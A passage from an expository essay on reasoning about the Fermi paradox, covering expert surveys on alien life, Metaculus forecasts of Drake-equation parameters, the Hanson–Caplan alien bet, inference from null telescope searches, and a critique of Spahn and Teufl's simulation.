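| Extraterrestrial life of at least a basic kind | 521 astrobiologists | 86.6% |
| Extraterrestrial life of at least a basic kind | 534 scientists in other fields | 88.4% |
| Extraterrestrials much larger and more complex than bacteria | Astrobiologists | 67.4% |
| Extraterrestrials with cognitive abilities like ours or better | Astrobiologists | 58.2% |

Only 10.2 per cent disagreed about intelligent life, and nearly a third were neutral. Other scientists agreed just as often as astrobiologists, which gives little support to the suspicion that astrobiologists are unusually hopeful. However, 2.4 per cent of the other scientists strongly disagreed about basic life, compared with 0.4 per cent of astrobiologists, so a few firm sceptics may avoid the field. Physicists and biologists gave similar answers.

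These percentages don't measure how probable the statements are, because someone who is 51 per cent sure of a statement and someone who is 99.9 per cent sure can both agree that it is likely. The statements also concern the whole universe, not just the Galaxy. Under Sandberg and colleagues' prior, there is a 62 per cent chance of another civilization in the observable universe but only a 48 per cent chance of one in the Galaxy. A person who held that prior could agree that intelligent life is likely elsewhere in the universe and still expect no other civilization in the Galaxy.

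Researchers disagree about whether the agreement is evidence that extraterrestrial life exists. Vickers and colleagues borrowed a scheme from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in which confidence depends on the level of agreement and the strength of the evidence. They concluded that moderate confidence in basic extraterrestrial life is justified. An anonymous reviewer objected that the evidence is "effectively zero". Vickers and colleagues replied that indirect evidence counts too, and asked four people at the UK Centre for Astrobiology to score the evidence. After about 20 minutes of discussion, the four settled on 7 out of 10.

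Agreement supports a claim only if experts would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Climate scientists' agreement on warming meets this condition because thermometer readings would have been different if the world were not warming. But if life had begun only on Earth, astronomers would still have found thousands of planets and chemists would still have found organic compounds in asteroids, so most astrobiologists would probably have given the same answers. The reviewer is therefore close to right on the question of whether life exists. The panel did point out that the statement is only that life is likely, and experts are better placed to judge that, but their judgement is then a prior rather than a finding.

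*From Extraterrestrial Microbes to Alien Intelligence* (2025) uses the 58.2 per cent to argue for moving research money towards searches for alien technology. The survey can't support that argument, because it included no question about whether intelligent life is close enough to detect. A search with a small chance of success may still be worth funding, depending on its cost and the value of a discovery.

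*Surveys on the Existence of Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life* (Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb, 2025) cites polls in which 47 per cent of people across 24 countries and 65 per cent of Americans believed in intelligent extraterrestrials. In the paper's own survey of 6,114 people, most of whom had degrees and a strong interest in science, about 95 per cent believed that intelligent extraterrestrials exist, including 63 per cent who said "definitely". Participants then learned that 58.2 per cent of experts agreed that they exist. Among the 5,106 participants who could recall that figure, the share saying "definitely" fell from 60.5 to 55.7 per cent, while the share of believers stayed at about 95 per cent.

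Eldadi and colleagues interpret this as resistance to expert opinion. But if expert agreement is weak evidence here, a small change is about right, and the original "definitely" is harder to defend. They also report that participants overestimated belief among experts, at 68 per cent instead of 58. These figures can't be compared, because participants weren't asked to estimate how many experts believe in intelligent extraterrestrials. The 68 per cent is the share of participants who thought that experts believe in them.

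In *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life*, Vickers, Cowie and colleagues asked astrobiologists about two announcements from 2025. Of 496 respondents, 6.6 per cent agreed that scientists had probably found life on the planet K2-18b, where astronomers had reported possible traces of gases linked to life. For a Martian rock called Cheyava Falls, 15.1 per cent of 424 agreed. To turn the answers into probabilities, they counted "disagree" as 25 per cent, "neutral" as 50 per cent, "agree" as 75 per cent and so on. The averages were 28 per cent for K2-18b and 41 per cent for the rock.

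The second figure does not mean there is a 41 per cent chance that the rock contains signs of life. A neutral answer may mean that the respondent preferred not to guess, and leaving those answers out lowers the averages to 20 and 35 per cent. The statements also contain the word "probably", so someone who thought the chance of life was 30 per cent should have disagreed with them. The comparison between the two cases is more reliable, because both surveys share these flaws. Vickers and colleagues had also registered the study in July 2024, before either announcement, which limited how far they could choose a method to suit the results. They plan to repeat both surveys in 2028. Changes in opinion will be more informative than the first results, because anyone can compare them with the new evidence.

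Sandberg reports in his FAQ that published estimates of N, the number of civilizations in the Galaxy, have fallen over time. The discovery that most stars have planets should have raised them, so something else must have outweighed it. Researchers may have found better arguments that life is rare, or decades of failed searches may have discouraged them. The mix of authors may also have changed. Sandberg thinks the literature leans towards optimism because sceptics write fewer papers on the subject, and if more sceptics began to publish, the average would fall without anyone changing their mind.

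If estimates of N keep falling over a long period, that is a reason to doubt the earlier ones. If people could have predicted that new evidence would lower their estimates, they should have lowered them at once. But a series of downward revisions can also happen by chance, and extending the trend would not lead to the true value of N.

### Forecasts and bets

People on the forecasting website Metaculus give probabilities for future events and receive scores when the outcomes are known. Its *Fermi Paradox Series* (2018) has eight questions and runs until September 2118. The table gives the pooled answers to *Drake's Equation 4th parameter f_l* (2018) and its companion questions on *n_e*, *f_i* and *L*.

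| Quantity | Forecasters | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitable planets per star | 176 | 0.05 | 0.007 to 0.34 |
| Fraction of those on which life emerges | 192 | 0.0009 | 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup> to 0.09 |
| Fraction of those on which intelligence evolves | 164 | 0.0003 | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 0.06 |
| Years for which a civilization stays detectable | 163 | 18,000 | 449 to 6.8 million |

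The forecasters also estimated that 16 per cent of planets with intelligent life are capable of interstellar communication. If two stars form each year, multiplying the medians gives an N of about 1 in 11,000. That repeats the mistake of using point estimates, which leave out the uncertainty. Using the top of every range in the table gives an N of about 4,000, and using the bottom gives 2.5 × 10<sup>−18</sup>.

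Forecasts like these make disagreements precise. The Metaculus forecasters put a 3.3 per cent chance on life emerging on fewer than one in 10<sup>31</sup> habitable planets, while Sandberg and colleagues' prior gives this a chance of about 27 per cent. Nobody can tell from the site who is closer, because according to Metaculus' *FAQ*, forecasters are scored only once the outcome is known, which for this series means 2118 at the earliest. Few of them will live to see a score, so most lose nothing by answering carelessly. The *FAQ* adds that a pooled forecast often beats any individual one if the whole group doesn't share a bias, but nobody can tell whether this group shares one without outcomes to compare.

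The pooled numbers can also be unstable. The Metaculus question *In how many years will humanity's descendants meet grabby aliens?* (2021) is due to be settled in 3000. Its median forecast was 3.4 million years with 93 forecasters and 287,000 years with 95. Both are well below the 200 million to 2 billion years that Hanson and colleagues' own model gives. The middle half of the later forecast ran from 255 years to 111 billion years, so its median is a poor summary of what the group expected.

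A bet makes careless answers more likely to lose money. Hanson, who thinks alien visits deserve a serious prior, made one with the economist Bryan Caplan, who is virtually sure that there have been none. Under the terms Caplan published on Econlib (2021), Hanson paid him 10 dollars in advance. If Caplan becomes convinced that aliens have visited the Earth during their lifetimes, he owes Hanson 10,000 dollars plus 5 per cent for each year since 2021. The bet ends when either of them dies.

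The odds are 1,000 to 1. If Hanson could also have earned 5 per cent a year elsewhere, the interest only makes up for the wait, and he breaks even at a 0.1 per cent chance of being paid. Someone who cares only about the money should take Hanson's side above that probability and Caplan's below it. The bet therefore sets limits on the two men's probabilities but does not reveal them, since Hanson would have had the same reason to accept at 0.2 per cent as at 20 per cent.

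Even those limits depend on the rate of interest. Suppose Caplan pays after 30 years. If Hanson could have earned 7 per cent a year elsewhere, then to break even he would need a 0.18 per cent chance of being paid. At 3 per cent a year, he would need only a 0.06 per cent chance.

The chance of being paid is also much smaller than the chance that aliens are here. Suppose Hanson thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of visits, a 5 per cent chance that convincing evidence would turn up in time if there were visits, and a 90 per cent chance that Caplan would then admit it and pay. Multiplying these gives Hanson a 0.45 per cent chance of being paid, which makes the bet a good one. If he instead puts the chance of visits at 1 per cent, his chance of being paid falls to 0.045 per cent, and the bet is a bad one. Someone could therefore refuse the bet and still take alien visits more seriously than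 most people do.

Trust matters because Caplan decides whether he is convinced. He would accept seeing the creatures in person, technology too advanced for him to imagine humans making it, or long, high-quality video confirmed by several prestigious news outlets. He says Hanson agreed to this because they are best friends. One reader suggested that strangers could use a neutral third party. Another remarked that money would be useless if aliens ever arrived, so even a winning bet would be worth little. A third thought 10 dollars was too little to show that Hanson was serious, which is a fair objection, since people often spend that much for fun. The bet also can't settle the question in Caplan's favour. He keeps the 10 dollars if no convincing evidence turns up, but a lack of evidence over two lifetimes would not show that no aliens had come.

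### Saying in advance what a search would show

Astronomers can't yet say how common life is, but they can work out what they should conclude if a future telescope finds none. Doing this in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. Balbi and Grimaldi (2020), in *Quantifying the information impact of future searches for exoplanetary biosignatures*, considered how finding life and finding none should each change beliefs. Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues (2025), in *What if we find nothing?*, focused on finding none and asked how many planets a survey would need to cover to draw a conclusion from that result.

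In the simplest case, a survey examines n planets, makes no mistakes and finds no life. The rule of three, used earlier for radio searches, then puts the 95 per cent upper limit on f, the fraction of such planets with life, at about 3 ÷ n. The exact limit is the value of f at which (1 − f)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, and the 3 comes from ln 0.05, which is about −3. For 40 planets, the rule gives 7.5 per cent and the exact limit is 7.2 per cent. Angerhausen and colleagues wanted 99.9 per cent confidence, which raises the limit to about 6.9 ÷ n because ln 0.001 is about −6.9. A survey then needs more than twice as many planets to reach the same limit.

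They applied their method to two proposed space telescopes, the Large Interferometer for Exoplanets (LIFE) and NASA's Habitable Worlds Observatory. The last column of the table comes from the exact version of the simple formula.

| Search that finds nothing | Planets | Upper limit, 99.9% confidence | Upper limit, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIFE, smaller design | 6 | 57% | 39% |
| LIFE, larger design | 16 | 28% | 17% |
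| Habitable Worlds Observatory, oxygen | 17 | 26% | 16% |
| Habitable Worlds Observatory, water | 20 | 23% | 14% |

Angerhausen and colleagues tried five priors and concluded that the choice hardly affects the results after 20 to 50 perfect observations. But after 20 planets without life, the 99.9 per cent upper limit still ranges from about 5 to about 33 per cent depending on the prior, and the average estimates of f differ far more. The average is 8 per cent with a prior that counts the Earth as a success and Mars and Venus as failures, 4.5 per cent with a prior that treats every fraction as equally likely, and 1 in 4,000 with their most pessimistic prior. In the Drake equation, this 320-fold difference would change N by the same factor. A survey of this size could rule out life on half of all suitable planets, but it could not distinguish one in a thousand from one in a trillion.

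Real observations will also be uncertain. If half the planets turn out to be the wrong kind, astronomers can compensate by observing twice as many. Uncertainty about the results is more serious. Angerhausen and colleagues consider a survey in which each negative result has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. Under their most cautious reading, a fifth of the planets that seem lifeless have life, so the best estimate of the share of planets with life can never fall below about 20 per cent, however many planets the survey covers.

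That reading is too pessimistic if the telescope misses a fifth of the inhabited planets it looks at, because it will miss few planets if few are inhabited. The limit then becomes 3 ÷ 0.8n, or about 4 per cent for 100 planets, and falls further as more planets are observed. Astronomers therefore need to say before the survey starts whether "80 per cent sure" describes how often the instrument detects life when it is present or how likely a particular planet is to be lifeless.

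They also need to choose a question they can answer with a telescope. Angerhausen and colleagues call the fraction of planets with life an ill-posed question for such a survey. It would be easier to count planets of a certain size and temperature with both methane and oxygen above set levels, but the count would give no information about life that produces other gases.

Planning for both outcomes also tests consistency. Someone's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. Anyone who agrees with Bostrom that fossils on Mars would be bad news must therefore count every sterile sample as good news, though only slightly good if they expected it. Sandberg and colleagues worked out in a supplement to their paper what it would mean to find alien ruins, a second form of life on Earth, or aliens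 at a known distance. Being consistent doesn't make the starting estimate right, because two people can both be consistent with very different starting estimates.

### Checking an argument from the inside

Stating a range for each unknown is useful only if the person believes the range. Sandberg writes in his FAQ that the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence evolves is uncertain by perhaps 100 orders of magnitude. The paper's main model uses a range from 0.001 to 1, because the full range would have made many graphs hard to interpret. He calls it a simple illustration, and the choice works against the paper's conclusion, since a lower minimum would make an empty Galaxy more likely. But a reader who saw only the table of inputs could think he was sure that intelligence evolves on at least one in a thousand planets with life.

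The reasons behind a range also need checking. Sandberg mentions an argument that the Earth has had about 5 billion species and one of them became intelligent, so the fraction of species that become intelligent is at least 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. If each trial is instead a whole set of 10 million species living at the same time, there have been 500 trials and the fraction is one in 500. Changing what counts as a trial changes the answer by a factor of 10 million. Both versions also ignore the selection effect that we were bound to find at least one success.

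It is harder to hold a favourite answer to the same standard as its rivals. Sandberg and Ćirković tried to do so with their own aestivation hypothesis, the idea that advanced civilizations are sleeping until the universe is colder and computers can do up to 10<sup>30</sup> times more with the same energy. They listed its assumptions, including that civilizations can solve coordination problems and keep control of their territory. They also predicted that sleeping civilizations would want to stop resources from going to waste, for example by preventing galaxies from losing gas, but astronomers see no sign of this. Sandberg says he thinks aliens are more likely to be absent or very far away. Readers can trust such a proposal more than one whose supporters explain away every failed prediction, though candour about a hypothesis doesn't make it more probable.

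### Changing a prior after seeing the data

The usual rule is to choose a prior before looking at the data, so that the same evidence doesn't count twice. All the priors on the Fermi question break this rule to some extent, because everyone who proposed one already knew that no one had found signs of aliens. Some people defend changing a prior after seeing the data, and an invented example about alien visits shows why.

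Suppose someone starts with a 50 per cent estimate that aliens are visiting the Earth, then considers the evidence, which consists of many blurry sightings and no clear ones. That pattern would be surprising if aliens were here, but so many sightings would also be surprising if they weren't. The person therefore treats the evidence as equally likely either way, and the estimate stays at 50 per cent, which seems far too high. Dividing the possibilities more finely gives a different answer.

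| Possibility | Prior | Fits the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors who would be obvious | 48% | No |
| Visitors who are only ever glimpsed | 2% | Yes |
| No visitors, and reliable witnesses | 10% | No |
| No visitors, and many mistaken witnesses | 40% | Yes |

The prior for visitors is still 50 per cent, but the posterior is now 2 ÷ 42, or about 5 per cent, because the likelihood has changed. The blurry sightings fit only a small part of the "visitors" half and most of the other half, so it was a mistake to call them equally likely under both hypotheses. Defenders of this method say that nobody can list every relevant possibility in advance, and that the data show where a rough list needs more detail. To avoid counting the evidence twice, people should give each new possibility the probability they would have given it before seeing the data.

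Critics answer that nobody can reliably remember what they would have thought, and that the method can produce almost any result. A believer in visitors could divide the last row again, giving 39 per cent to ordinary mistakes and 1 per cent to trained pilots making exactly the mistakes reported. If only the 1 per cent fits the evidence, the posterior for visitors rises to 2 ÷ 3, or 67 per cent. Critics also point out that someone who bets on the old probabilities and later on the revised ones can lose money whatever the truth is, if the person taking the bets can predict the revision.

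A researcher with plenty of data can repair a model more safely by using one part of the data to choose the categories and the rest to test them. Another option is to keep both the old and the new model and give each some weight. The Fermi observation is a single silence and can't be split, but anyone who revises a prior can still publish the results from both versions and allow rival hypotheses the same extra detail. If the conclusion changes with every reasonable way of dividing the possibilities, it comes from the choice of division rather than the evidence.

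### A checklist applied to one argument

Spahn and Teufl conclude from their simulation that if the Earth is a typical planet, the Fermi paradox is probably not a paradox. Their paper is recent and explicit enough to check point by point.

| Check | How the paper does |
|---|---|
| Does the calculation match the claim? | Partly: it covers signals but not visitors |
| Is there a reasoned range for every unknown? | Eight have ranges, mostly without strong reasons, and the detection distance has a single value |
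| Do the authors vary their assumptions? | Yes, both one at a time and together |
| Does the summary fit the spread of results? | Poorly: the results have two peaks, but the paper reports medians |
| Is the standard for a "paradox" fair? | No: it counts silence as a paradox too readily |
| Do the authors say what would change their minds? | Only in part: they expect better data on planets to narrow one input |

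Spahn and Teufl are open about how much their assumptions matter. In the example where lower risks of falling back to primitive life raised the limit on the chance of contact to 1, shortening the average space age from 1,000 to 100 years lowered that limit to 0.43, and also making red dwarfs more hostile lowered it to just under 0.16. They also admit that if alien signals were as weak as our own radio leakage, the chance of contact would be below 0.001. The distance of 500 light-years therefore needed a range, just as the other unknowns did.

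The medians understate how surprising silence should be. When a tenth of stars have a habitable planet, the chance of contact is 0.05 or less in 45 per cent of the settings, but close to 1 in many of the others. If contact were almost impossible in 55 per cent of settings and almost certain in the rest, the median chance would be close to zero, yet someone who considered all the settings equally likely should have put the chance of contact at about 45 per cent.

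Spahn and Teufl's standard for a paradox errs in the other direction. They borrow the 0.05 threshold from statistical testing and count a setting as a solution only if the chance of contact is no higher than that. They even describe 0.23 as arguably high enough to make the silence a paradox. But a 23 per cent chance of contact is a 77 per cent chance of silence, so we should expect silence. Despite both problems, their narrower point holds that under many assumptions we shouldn't be surprised to have heard nothing. The simulation doesn't support their broader claim about the Fermi paradox because it leaves out settlement.

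### Whether the skill carries over

None of these surveys, forecasts, bets or papers tests whether people who reason well about the Fermi question also reason better about other subjects. A careful argument about aliens shows that its author reasoned carefully in one case, on a subject where no outcome could reveal a mistake.

Metaculus scores its users on questions that get settled, so researchers could check whether users who give consistent answers about the Drake equation also have better records on those questions. A positive result might only mean that skilled forecasters are consistent about everything. To test whether practice on the Fermi question improves forecasting, a teacher could train half a class on it and the other half on an unrelated subject, then give both halves the same forecasting questions and compare their scores once the answers are known.
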